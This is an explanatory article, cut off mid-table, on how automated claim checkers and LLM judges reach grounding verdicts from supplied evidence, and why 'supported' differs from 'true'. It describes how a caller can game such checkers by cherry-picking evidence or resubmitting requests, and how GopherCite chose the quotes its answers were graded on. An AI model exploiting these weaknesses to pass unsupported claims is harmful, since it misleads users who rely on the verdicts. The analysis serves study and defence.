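# Verification against supplied evidence: what a checker's verdict is worth when someone else chooses the documents

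## What a verdict against supplied evidence says, and what it leaves open

Automated claim verification uses software to decide whether evidence supports a statement. Such software appears in fact-checking research and in many products built on large language models, where it screens a chatbot's answers before a user sees them or grades them afterwards. Much of this software compares the statement only with documents that the sender of the request chose and included.

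A *checker* is any system that takes a claim and some evidence and returns a *verdict* on whether the evidence supports the claim. The *caller* is the person or program that sends the request and supplies the evidence. The *evidence packet* is the exact set of documents or passages that the checker reads for one verdict. In symbols:

V(c, E) → v

Here c is the claim, E the packet and v the verdict, which may be a label or a score between 0 and 1. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) write the judging step of their own fact-checker in almost the same way, as J(c, E), with four possible verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, and conflicting evidence. The function takes only the claim and the packet as inputs, not the state of the world or the process by which somebody arrived at the packet.

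Packets usually come from *retrieval*, searching a collection or the web for passages and placing them in a model's input. In Pavlíček and colleagues' system, a search returns up to 40 candidate passages and the packet holds at most eight, so a selection step has to drop most of them. They illustrate the difficulty with an invented claim, that the founder of Acme was born in France. Settling it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. The only content word the third passage shares with the claim is "France", so a single search may well miss it. A packet can therefore be incomplete without anyone intending it.

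Many checkers are *LLM judges*, which means that somebody has instructed a large language model, in ordinary English, to give the verdict. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for testing question-answering systems on company documents, uses a typical set of instructions. The judge must split an answer into individual claims, search the retrieved passages for each one, and mark it supported, partially supported or unsupported. The score follows by arithmetic:

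score = (supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / all claims

The instructions define this score as a measure of grounding in the retrieved evidence, not of factual correctness. However, they also count common knowledge and trivially true statements as supported without a passage, which doesn't quite fit that definition. The model can then judge those statements using its *parametric knowledge*, which is what it learned in training rather than from its input.

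*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tests these sources of knowledge separately, with one score for answers based on a supplied document, another for answers from the model's own parameters and another for answers found with a search tool. The separation matters because, as *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) points out for geographic questions, testing correctness alone does not distinguish a model that used the supplied text from one that ignored it and happened to be right.

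### What the caller sends and what comes back

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a commercial checker. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a model writes its answer from retrieved passages.) The caller sends an "answer candidate" and up to 200 "facts" of up to 10,000 characters each. The service returns citations and a support score from 0 to 1, which loosely approximates the fraction of the answer's claims that the facts support. Google says the service responds in under half a second, which is fast enough for a chatbot to check every answer and filter out those that look unsupported.

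In the worked example, the facts are two short texts about the film *Titanic*. An answer that names James Cameron as director and 1997 as the release year scores 0.99. If the answer's second sentence instead says that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet, the score drops to 0.54. Winslet did star in it, but the service treats each sentence as one claim and gives no partial credit.

The interface uses "facts" to mean whatever text the caller supplies. Google Cloud's *Method*, the field-by-field reference for the same service, specifies that every cited passage derives from the facts in the request. Each fact consists of a text and optional attributes, such as author or source, which the caller also writes. Google gives the example of the text "Toronto is the capital of Ontario" with "Wikipedia" as its author. The claim that Wikipedia cites Toronto as the capital then counts as grounded,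 and the claim that the Government of Ontario says so counts as less well grounded. If the caller entered "Government of Ontario" as the author instead, the ranking should reverse, even though the text's real author would be unchanged. The request has no dedicated field for describing the search that produced the facts or what the caller left out.

The documentation is inconsistent about what the score means. Most of it defines the score as agreement with the given facts, but one sentence describes it as an indication of "the overall accuracy of the response". These mean the same thing only when the facts are accurate and cover the question, and the service has nothing to check the facts against.

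Microsoft's *Groundedness judge & scorer* describes an LLM judge that works the same way. The caller passes in the user's question, the response and some context, and gets back "yes" or "no" with a written rationale. Given the context "Paris is the capital of France", the answer "Paris" gets a yes. If the answer adds that Paris has a population of 10 million, the verdict is no. The judge rejects the longer answer because the context doesn't include the city's population, so the verdict doesn't establish whether the figure is correct.

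### Attribution, faithfulness and truth

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines the relation that these products try to measure, in a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. A statement s is attributable to P, the passages that a system provides with it, if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The definition applies to statements that a reader can understand on their own once the time of speaking is fixed.

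In one example, P is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. The statement s is that Harrison was 25 years old when the album came out. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but the hearer can work it out from the dates, so it is reasonable to say "According to P, George Harrison was 25 years old when his album came out". In a real conversation, the system might answer only "he was 25 years old". The full definition therefore replaces such a fragment with a paraphrase that stands on its own (an "explicature") and tests the paraphrase. Human raters mark an output attributable only if the source supports all of it, and they fail it for misleading wording or a slightly altered detail.

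Suppose somebody edits the paragraph so that Harrison's year of birth reads 1940. "According to P, he was 28" then passes and "According to P, he was 25" fails, and the test has worked as it should. Rashkin and colleagues decline to make absolute judgements about factuality. They assume that the source is a reference and leave its quality to other measures, which anyone assessing factuality would have to use alongside AIS.

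*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) gives separate scores for the credibility of the websites that assistants cite and the groundedness of their answers. The choice of assistant affected credibility most. Credibility also differed significantly depending on whether the user wrote as a fact-checker or as someone who believed the claim, so the user's wording helps determine which evidence is supplied.

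*Faithfulness*, or groundedness, extends attribution from a single claim to a whole text. A text is faithful if its given documents support everything in it, whether or not those documents are true. For an influential study of summarisation, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people compare news articles with one-sentence summaries and mark every span that the article did not support. The researchers called such a span a hallucination even when it was correct. One model added the year 2016 to its summary of an article about the contest for mayor of London. The year was correct but did not appear in the article, so it was a "factual hallucination".

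The opposite mismatch appears in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which studies summaries of documents that may contain a deliberately false claim. Under its grading rubric, a summary earns the label "faithful" if it repeats the claim at full strength, but not if it softens or corrects it, so a model scores lower for telling the reader the truth.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, put the separation into a theorem. Let K(r) be the content of a response r, and let E\* be everything that follows from the evidence E by permitted steps of reasoning. The response is grounded when K(r) ⊆ E\*. Truth does not occur in that expression, so the response and the evidence settle the matter between them. To show that grounding and truth are logically independent, the proof needs only one mismatch in each direction, and Karpowicz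 gives an everyday case of each:

- A model has documents about Australia's population and largest cities, and answers that the capital is Canberra. This is true and ungrounded.
- A document states that water boils at 100°C at every altitude, and a model repeats the figure for the summit of Everest, where the real value is near 70°C. This is grounded and false.

Support and truth can be correlated even though neither implies the other. Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material their summarisers added from outside the article was wrong. Lack of support was therefore a good sign of error for those systems, which are now several generations old. How well support predicts truth, however, depends on what the documents are and who chose them.

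### GopherCite and the Red Bull answer

DeepMind ran into this problem with GopherCite, a question-answering system built on a 280-billion-parameter model and described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). GopherCite took pages from Google Search, wrote an answer and attached a verbatim quote as evidence. Human raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply, and as supported if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. A second model, trained on these ratings, scored candidate answers so that the best could be chosen. It saw the answer and the quote but not the rest of the page. In effect, GopherCite chose the evidence used to judge its own answer.

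GopherCite did well on ordinary factual questions, and raters found 80% of its answers in one test set both plausible and supported. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to draw false answers, that figure was 59.3%. In a separate rating of the same TruthfulQA answers, done without the quotes but with lists of correct and incorrect answers, only 22.4% were judged truthful, and 22.2% both truthful and informative. Because both ratings cover the same answers, at least 36.9% of the answers must have been supported and plausible but untrue, which is more than six in ten of those that passed the first rating.

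The quotes did not make the model more truthful, either. Gopher, the underlying model without the quoting, was truthful 31.0% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors Gopher, because an evasive answer can count as truthful and Gopher gave informative answers less often (82.2% of the time, against 96.9% with quoting).

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The answer passed as plausible and supported, although it is false. The system also answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, using a plot summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451* as evidence.

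Some of this is lenient rating. The instructions told raters to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false, and their comments suggest that they saw the problem. The Red Bull answer would also fail a strict reading of the "according to" test, because the page presents wings as the slogan's promise, not as an effect of the drink. Menick and colleagues also found a deeper cause in the format, which requires a quote for every answer. If the search finds no page stating that Red Bull cannot make wings grow, there is nothing to quote for the true answer, but there is an advertising slogan to quote for the false one. They contrast this with a question about what percentage of the brain people use, which GopherCite answered correctly by quoting an article that debunks the ten-per-cent myth. A system that has to cite sources will tend to do better on falsehoods that someone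 has refuted in writing.

Citing sources has since become routine. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six commercial models that were told to cite what they consulted. Between 84.7% and 98.3% of the responses contained at least one link, but citation rates did not track accuracy. Errors of the Red Bull type still occur. According to TechSpot, the Welsh journalist Ben Black made up a story in 2020 that his town, Cwmbran, held the Guinness World Record for the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He labelled it an April Fools' joke the same afternoon, but by the next day a larger news site had copied it, and the site would not take it down. Five years later, Google's AI search summary presented the record as fact, according to the BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'*. A checker with the copied article in its packet would have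 returned "supported", and that verdict would have been correct about the packet.

### Four conditions between "supported" and "true"

A reader who wants to conclude from the verdict "supported" that a claim is true has to rely on four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The checker has read the packet correctly.
2. The documents are genuine: they come from where they appear to come from, and nobody has altered them.
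3. What the documents say is true.
4. The packet omits nothing decisive.

Misreading can make a verdict wrong even when the evidence is perfect. Pavlíček and colleagues report a case from FEVER, a collection of test claims based on Wikipedia. The claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. The packet contained a sentence stating that the holiday honours exactly those contributions. The LLM judge wrote in its reasoning that the evidence refuted the claim, but then entered "supported" in the verdict field. Because no passage backed that verdict, an automatic rule changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. We can measure how often checkers misread honest evidence, but measuring reading accuracy can't show whether the other three conditions hold.

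A genuine document can contain false claims, as the news site's article about Cwmbran does, and a forged laboratory report might happen to state a correct result. Genuineness still matters because readers seldom verify a document's contents. They trust it because of who issued it, and they no longer have that reason if the document is forged.

If a claim follows strictly from the packet, and everything in the packet is true, then the claim is true, and no further document can change that. The list is therefore longer than it needs to be for a claim like Harrison's age. But the evidence for most claims that people want checked makes them likely without entailing them, so one more document can overturn the conclusion.

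Suppose researchers have run ten trials of a drug. In three, patients who took it did better than those on a placebo, and in the other seven there was no difference. A caller who wants a favourable verdict on the claim "the drug works" sends the checker the three positive reports and withholds the other seven. The three reports are genuine and accurate about their own patients, and the checker reads them correctly and returns "supported". Only the last condition fails, because the packet omits seven reports that would have changed the verdict.

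R is the complete record, here all ten reports. The user wants to know V(c, R), but the checker computes V(c, E), where E is a packet the caller drew from R. Menick and colleagues gave much the same warning about quotations, noting that a study can look convincing to someone who does not know that several others failed to replicate it. The "according to" test offers little protection, because a hearer might reasonably affirm that, according to these three reports, the drug works. The narrower claim that three trials found a benefit would be true whatever the caller held back, but the caller usually writes the claim as well.

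A stricter checker could answer "not enough information" whenever it receives only three trials. But it would then give the same answer to an honest caller studying a newer drug that has been tested in only three trials. The two callers can send requests of exactly the same form, and they differ in how many reports exist outside the packet.

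## How checkers reach a verdict, and how often they misread honest evidence

Most checkers split a text into claims, match each claim to passages in the supplied documents, decide whether those passages support it, and combine the decisions into a score. Researchers can measure how well a checker reads by giving it untampered documents and comparing its verdicts with those of people who read the same documents.

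### One answer, four claims

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example that works for all four steps. The document is a transcript in which Lin and Trippler discuss what airlines can control. Lin says some airlines will claim that weather and labour problems are outside their control. Trippler first replies that "those are in their control", then makes an exception for weather but not for labour. A language model condensed this into one sentence: some airlines think that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree".

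Splitting the sentence gives four claims:

1. Some airlines say that weather is out of their hands.
2. Some airlines say that labour problems are out of their hands.
3. Experts reject weather as an excuse.
4. Experts reject labour problems as an excuse.

Lin's remark bears on claims 1 and 2, and Trippler's reply on claims 3 and 4. The word "those" in the reply makes sense only with Lin's remark, so the packet needs both. The passages support claims 1, 2 and 4. Claim 3 fails because Trippler accepts weather as an excuse.

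The score depends on the rule for combining these decisions. Averaging gives 3/4, or 0.75. Tang and colleagues require every fact in a sentence to hold, so the sentence is unsupported and scores 0. If a judge with WinSyn's instructions marked claim 3 as partially supported, because Trippler at first rejected both excuses, the average would be 3.5/4, or 0.875.

Where a packet holds several documents, Tang and colleagues take the best result from any one of them:

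V(c, E) = max M(D, c), over all documents D in E

M(D, c) is 1 if document D supports claim c and 0 otherwise, whether D contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it. One supporting document is therefore enough for a "supported" verdict, and no other document in the packet can lower the score.

Reading errors also accumulate across claims. Suppose a checker passes 80% of supported claims and flags 80% of unsupported ones, and its errors are independent. If every claim has to pass, an answer with four supported claims passes only 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and an answer with one unsupported claim among the four passes 10% of the time (0.8³ × 0.2). If the score is instead the share of claims that pass, the same two answers average 0.80 and 0.65, although a perfect checker would give them 1 and 0.75.

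Splitting a text into individual facts requires many checks. Tang and colleagues cite biographies of 110 to 150 words that break into 26 to 41 facts each, so comparing every fact in one biography with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. Splitting also did little to improve accuracy in their tests. GPT-4 rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, and their own best model fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with newer models and found changes of less than one point. Splitting still helps to show a reader which part of a sentence is wrong, and to search for evidence on each part separately.

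### Small trained classifiers

One way to build a checker is to train a small model only for that task. The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters and learned from 35,000 examples. About 21,000 of these came from ANLI, an existing textual inference dataset. Tang and colleagues made the other 14,000 using GPT-4. For each fact in a claim, they had GPT-4 write two sentences that supported the fact only when combined, and then a document containing all the sentences. A second version of the document omitted one of these sentences, so it looked almost the same but probably no longer supported the claim. They made further examples by deleting sentences from real documents.

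They also assembled a benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, from ten existing collections of claims, each paired with a document and a human label. The documents include news, interviews, Wikipedia paragraphs and web text, and models wrote most of the claims. The measure is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims flagged)

A coin toss scores 50%. MiniCheck scored 74.7% in 2024, just below GPT-4's 75.3%, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost.

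Several systems have since passed it. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, Bespoke Labs took the lead with a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck trained on text written by a much larger open model, Llama-3.1-405B. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 77.4% for that version and 78.1% for a model with only 1 billion parameters, trained to write out its reasoning before the verdict. Without the reasoning, the small model scored 57.5%.

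Hobbs and Hinson (*GauntletScore*, November 2026) found that the best published average score was about 79.5%, on a benchmark that had grown to eleven datasets and 29,320 test claims. The five leading systems were "decision models", which return probabilities for fixed questions instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson's own product, which combines three models, scored 79.51%, statistically tied with the leader.

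A gain of about five points in two years looks small given how much language models improved. The human labels are probably part of the reason. Si and colleagues cite an audit of two benchmarks, LLM-AggreFact and HoVer, in which 9.1% of the examples were judged ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. ExpertQA, one of the eleven datasets, shows the effect. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on it in 2024, and the six leading systems of November 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. On a cleaned version, GPT-5.2 reached 82.6. That figure is macro-F1, a different measure, but the change of measure is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

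Across the whole cleaned benchmark, GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1 and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck averaged 80.7. FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model that Si and colleagues trained on 28,000 filtered examples to explain each verdict, averaged 86.4.

Benchmark scores don't always carry over to other material. *ThinknCheck* reports that the same 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 50.0% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, which is no better than guessing. The paper's own model scored 64.7%.

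### Prompted judges

An LLM judge needs no special training, only instructions, and their wording can matter a great deal. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used such judges to grade long answers based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A single ungrounded claim fails the whole answer. Three judges grade each answer, and the leaderboard averages their scores because models tend to favour their own outputs.

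Jacovi and colleagues tested seven versions of the judge's instructions on 402 answers that people had labelled. With GPT-4o as the judge, between 18% and 98% of the ungrounded answers passed, depending only on the version. Under the strictest version, GPT-4o also failed 39% of the grounded answers. With the versions they chose, the three judges still passed between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded answers, and their balanced accuracy was roughly 69% to 75%.

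*The FACTS Leaderboard* has since introduced a second version of the test with what it calls "significantly improved judge models". When the first version launched, Google DeepMind (2024) listed a top score of 83.6%, for an early Gemini 2.0 model. The top score in the second version was 74.2%, for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores are for the models that wrote the answers, so a newer model scoring lower on much the same task suggests that the new judges are stricter.

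A judge also improves if it can see how people graded similar texts. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, FaithJudge, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. It shows the judge other summaries of the same article with the errors that human annotators marked in them. They tested it on FaithBench, a deliberately hard set of 75 articles with ten summaries each. The articles were chosen because earlier checkers disagreed on them. o3-mini reached 68.8% balanced accuracy with ordinary instructions and 84.0% with the annotated examples. With the examples, it caught 322 of 396 summaries with clear errors (81%) and passed 176 of 203 clean ones (87%).

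The method needs human annotations of the document under review. An organisation that compares many models on a fixed set of articles can collect these once, but a service that receives a new packet of documents with every request would need new annotations each time.

FaithBench has a separate label for additions that are true but absent from the article. FaithJudge passed 50 of 84 such summaries and flagged the other 34, so its verdicts on them were close to arbitrary. The next section covers other ways a judge's prior beliefs can influence its reading.

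### Probes on a model's hidden states

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, its hidden states, before it produces any words. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a verdict off those numbers. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, feed the source passages, the question and the finished answer into a model that did not write the answer and that generates nothing itself. They take the hidden states from a middle layer, average them over the words of the answer, and compress the result to 512 numbers, x. The probe then computes

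P(unsupported) = σ(w · x + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from training, and the function σ turns any number into a probability. Because the probe needs only the text of an answer, it also works for models whose internals are not accessible.

Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probe on 15,090 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked every unsupported passage, and tested it on 2,700 further answers. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes scored 0.879 to 0.894, depending on which model read the text. Averaging the probe's output with that of a classifier that marks unsupported words raised the best figure to 0.924.

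Rathmayr and colleagues also asked the same four models directly whether any part of the answer was unsupported. The models scored between 0.418 and 0.728, based on the probability each gave to "yes". Their hidden states therefore held information about support that their stated verdicts did not.

This doesn't make probes better than judges in general, because the probe learned from 15,090 labelled answers and the prompted models had none. In *SIRIN*, Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026) compared the designs on the three kinds of task in RAGTruth and also trained a judge on the labels. That 4-billion-parameter judge scored 0.918 to 0.935, compared with 0.828 to 0.880 for their best probes and 0.820 to 0.888 for GPT-5.4-mini, which was given instructions but not trained on the labels. Where labels are plentiful, a trained judge currently performs best of the three.

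The probes did worse where bad answers were rare. Across the whole test, in which 35% of the answers had unsupported content, their F1 scores were 0.738 to 0.763. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of bad answers caught.) On answers from the two models that produced unsupported content only about 10% of the time, the best probe's F1 fell to about 0.40. The lower share of bad answers could by itself explain most of this drop. A checker that catches 80% of bad answers and passes 80% of good ones from every model has an F1 of 0.74 when 35% of answers are bad and 0.44 when 10% are.

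### What an error rate means in use

The same arithmetic determines what a flag or a pass is worth to a user. Take 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported, and a checker with 80% sensitivity (it flags 80% of the unsupported claims) and 80% specificity (it passes 80% of the supported ones):

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Supported claims | 180 | 720 | 900 |
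| All claims | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flagged claims (31%) are unsupported, so more than two in three flags are false alarms. Of the 740 claims that pass, 20 are unsupported. The checker therefore cuts the unsupported share of the claims that reach the user from 10% to just under 3%, but it also holds back a fifth of the supported claims.

In general, if p is the share of claims that are unsupported, s the sensitivity and t the specificity, then

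share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + (1 − t)(1 − p))

share of passes that are wrong = (1 − s)p / ((1 − s)p + t(1 − p))

The 10% figure is realistic for current systems. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, on which the newest models from four large developers added unsupported material to between 6.5% and 19.2% of their summaries.

Real checkers rarely have equal sensitivity and specificity. Two commercial decision models in Hobbs and Hinson's study each passed about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. If 10% of claims were unsupported, about 40% of their flags would be right and about 4% of their passes would be wrong. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, and the balance a buyer wants will depend on whether false alarms or missed errors worry them more.

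The caller influences p. If half of the claims someone submits are unsupported, then 20% of the claims that pass the 80% checker are unsupported, even though the checker's accuracy has not changed. Any error rate for "supported" verdicts therefore holds only for a particular mix of claims.

### Where a fact-checker lost its verdicts

Benchmarks such as LLM-AggreFact supply the document to the checker. In a complete fact-checking system, a wrong verdict can come from a failed search as well as from the checker's own error, and overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. Pavlíček and colleagues separated them by tracking the evidence from the collection to the final verdict.

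The 293 claims came from three datasets. FEVER pairs claims derived from Wikipedia with the sentences that support or refute them, and labels the remaining claims "not enough information". FEVER 2.0 adds claims that people wrote to defeat automated systems. AVeriTeC pairs real-world claims with evidence from the web, written as questions and answers, and has a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The judge was an open model with 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models.

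In the first condition, the system searched small collections that contained only evidence selected by the datasets' annotators, so the evidence was easy to find by design. Of the 293 claims, 228 came with annotated evidence, and a single search put all of that evidence into the packet for 226 of them. The final verdicts were still correct for only 81.0% of the FEVER claims, 74.2% of the FEVER 2.0 claims and 65.0% of the AVeriTeC claims, where answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66%.

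In the second condition, the same system searched the full collections: 5.4 million Wikipedia pages for the two FEVER datasets and 72,768 archived web documents for AVeriTeC. Accuracy fell by 19, 17 and 29 points. The errors on the 228 claims with annotated evidence arose in different places:

| Where the error arose | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
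| Evidence in the collection but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence found but left out of the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Software failure | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong verdict with complete evidence in the packet | 56 | 20 |
| All errors | 62 | 90 |

In the small collections, 56 of the 62 errors occurred when the packet contained complete evidence. These errors affected about a quarter of the 226 complete packets. The error rate was 8 of 65 on FEVER, 15 of 62 on FEVER 2.0, and 33 of 99 on AVeriTeC, where a verdict more often depends on an inference.

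Far fewer packets were complete in the full collections, so the fall from 56 to 20 doesn't mean that the judge read better there. The two AVeriTeC counts also measure different things, because in the full collections Pavlíček and colleagues could only check whether a passage from every cited page was in the packet, and it may have been the wrong passage.

Another 16 errors in the small collections were on Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information". The system was right on 49 of the 65 such claims in the small collections but only 14 in the full one, which accounts for nearly all of the accuracy lost on Wikipedia in the second condition. Once the search could find pages on the right subject, the judge usually returned "supported" or "refuted". Nobody checked whether some of those verdicts were justified and the labels wrong.

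More searching didn't solve the problem. An agent that chose its own searches used eight to eleven model calls per claim in the full collections, compared with about one for the simple system. Its gains and losses on the three datasets were too small to distinguish from chance. On 714 fresh Wikipedia claims, it scored 54.2% and the simple system 55.7%.

### Rules that overturned correct verdicts

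Some of the 56 errors came from the system's validation rules rather than from misreading. The system changed any verdict that broke a rule to "not enough information". For example, a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" had to rest on at least one passage that the judge had marked as pointing that way. If a claim contained a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checked whether the passages established who said what and when.

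In the small collections, the rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten went from right to wrong, five went from wrong to right, and nine went from one wrong verdict to another. This left five fewer correct verdicts overall and six fewer on AVeriTeC, where accuracy dropped from 71% to 65%.

The rule about reporting words caused most of the harm, removing seven correct verdicts in ten interventions. In one of the seven, the judge had correctly refuted the claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by 11 March 2020, using a passage that reported no confirmed cases on that date. The word "declared" triggered the rule, and the system withdrew the refutation. The claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states" also triggered the rule, which matched "states" as a verb.

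The Labor Day claim shows a different failure. The rule correctly rejected a verdict that contradicted the judge's own reasoning, but it could only replace it with another wrong one. Pavlíček and colleagues found five such cases. In all five, the judge's notes on the passages pointed to the correct label, so a rule that took the verdict from the notes would have corrected them.

There is still a case for validation because, as Pavlíček and colleagues point out, readers gain little from a verdict, even a correct one, if nobody can show them the passage behind it. Their results are a reason to measure a rule's error rate before relying on it, which requires keeping the judge's verdict from before the rule is applied.

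The judge also left 15 cases undecided even though it had complete evidence and the correct label was "supported" or "refuted". In one, the evidence described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, but the judge did not conclude that the film is not horror. In others, it had evidence that a story came from a satirical website, but it answered that the passages did not address the event. Some cases required only arithmetic, such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage.

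A larger model might avoid some of these errors, but size alone did not guarantee it. Pavlíček and colleagues gave the same packets to ten open models with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Every model gave a final verdict of "not enough information" on some of the 215 claims labelled "supported" or "refuted". The smallest model did so least often, on 17 claims. The largest did so on 28, and the highest count for any model was 82. Nobody had verified that the packets were complete, so some of these verdicts may have been justified.

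### The risk left by honest, complete evidence

A checker can misread evidence in either direction even when the packet is genuine and complete. The 9-billion-parameter system got about one verdict in four wrong, including the errors that its rules introduced. That figure comes from one small model tested on claims its developers had already used, and it should not be applied to GPT-5.2 or its successors. Those models are more accurate, but an average of 86.1 on a cleaned benchmark still leaves a good deal of error.

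Some of the disagreement will remain however well checkers read the evidence, because it concerns how much proof a verdict needs. For example, an operator can set a policy in the instructions on whether a story's satirical origin refutes it.

Verdicts can also vary by chance. When Pavlíček and colleagues ran their system on the small collections a second time, the judge received identical requests for all 293 claims but changed its verdict on 20 of them. A caller who can resubmit a rejected claim could sometimes get a favorable verdict without changing the evidence.

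Using two independent models reduces the error on easy claims. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepted a claim immediately if both of its fast models found it supported with high confidence. This happened for 5,911 claims, a fifth of the benchmark, and the verdict was right for 98.7% of them. The remaining four-fifths needed a third, more expensive model. But the two fast models read the same document, so their agreement reduces only the risk of misreading. If the packet contained the three favourable drug trials and not the other seven, both models could read it correctly and still pass the claim that the drug works.

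## When the evidence conflicts with what the checker already believes

When the evidence is honest, a checker can return the right verdict without using it. The checker may have learned the answer in training or inferred it from the wording of the claim. Accuracy figures like those in the previous section can't rule this out, because the packet usually supports the true answer. To test for it, researchers keep the claim the same and change the evidence. If the new evidence calls for a different verdict and the checker repeats the old one, it didn't base that verdict on the evidence.

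### Verdicts from the claim alone

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a classifier on FEVER claims without the evidence. It picked the correct label out of three 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. A leading system that read the evidence scored only about eight points higher.

Most of this came from the claims' wording. Crowd workers had written FEVER's false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. In the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" and 90% of those of "yet to" were in refuted claims. World knowledge seems to have mattered less. A simpler claim-only classifier's accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1% when the researchers replaced its pretrained word representations with random ones.

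They then built a test that nobody can pass from the claim alone. For example, one original pair contains the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence supporting it. The researchers added a claim that he is an American actor and a made-up sentence supporting that. Matching each claim with each sentence gives four pairs, in which each claim is supported once and refuted once. Three systems that read evidence had scored between 81% and 86% on ordinary FEVER claims. They scored between 56% and 59% on the new pairs, where random guessing would score 50%.

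*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) introduces VitaminC, a dataset of more than 400,000 pairs of claims and evidence built using Wikipedia's edit history. An edit that changes a fact leaves two nearly identical sentences, and annotators wrote claims that one sentence supports and the other refutes. For example, one edit raised the Toyota Prius's total sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, which reverses the verdict on a claim that sales exceeded 5 million. A model trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of the contrasting cases, compared with 86% when VitaminC was added to its training.

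Large language models can judge claims without giveaway phrases because they have learned so many facts in training. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 out of 100 on nine datasets with no evidence, while a method that used retrieved documents averaged 76.5. This background knowledge helps someone who wants to know whether a claim is true, but it also makes accuracy a weaker sign that the checker used the supplied evidence.

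### The swapped-reference experiment

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests this conflict in LLM judges that grade answers to questions. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must mark the candidate correct if it agrees with the reference. The supplied evidence is therefore a single short answer, which should be trivial to read.

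For each question, the researchers kept the original reference and made a false one, then wrote one candidate answer to match each. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan and the swapped one is Bing Russell, an actor with no connection to the story. This gives four pairings:

- reference Shere Khan, candidate Shere Khan: correct
- reference Shere Khan, candidate Bing Russell: incorrect
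- reference Bing Russell, candidate Shere Khan: incorrect
- reference Bing Russell, candidate Bing Russell: correct

The measure is the difference in accuracy between the two references:

accuracy gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that grades strictly by the reference has a gap of zero. One that ignores the reference and grades from its own correct knowledge gets both Bing Russell pairings wrong, so its gap is 100 points.

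The thirteen judges were three GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. Lee and colleagues took about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (general questions), PopQA (facts about people and works) and SciQ (science), and 452 from FreshQA (which includes facts that change over time). They made false references in two main ways. A random swap replaces the correct answer with another answer of the same type from the dataset, so the result is often absurd. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made of.

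SciQ produced the largest drops. The table gives accuracy in per cent on that dataset, with the original reference and then with the swapped one:

| Judge | Random swap | Plausible swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 |
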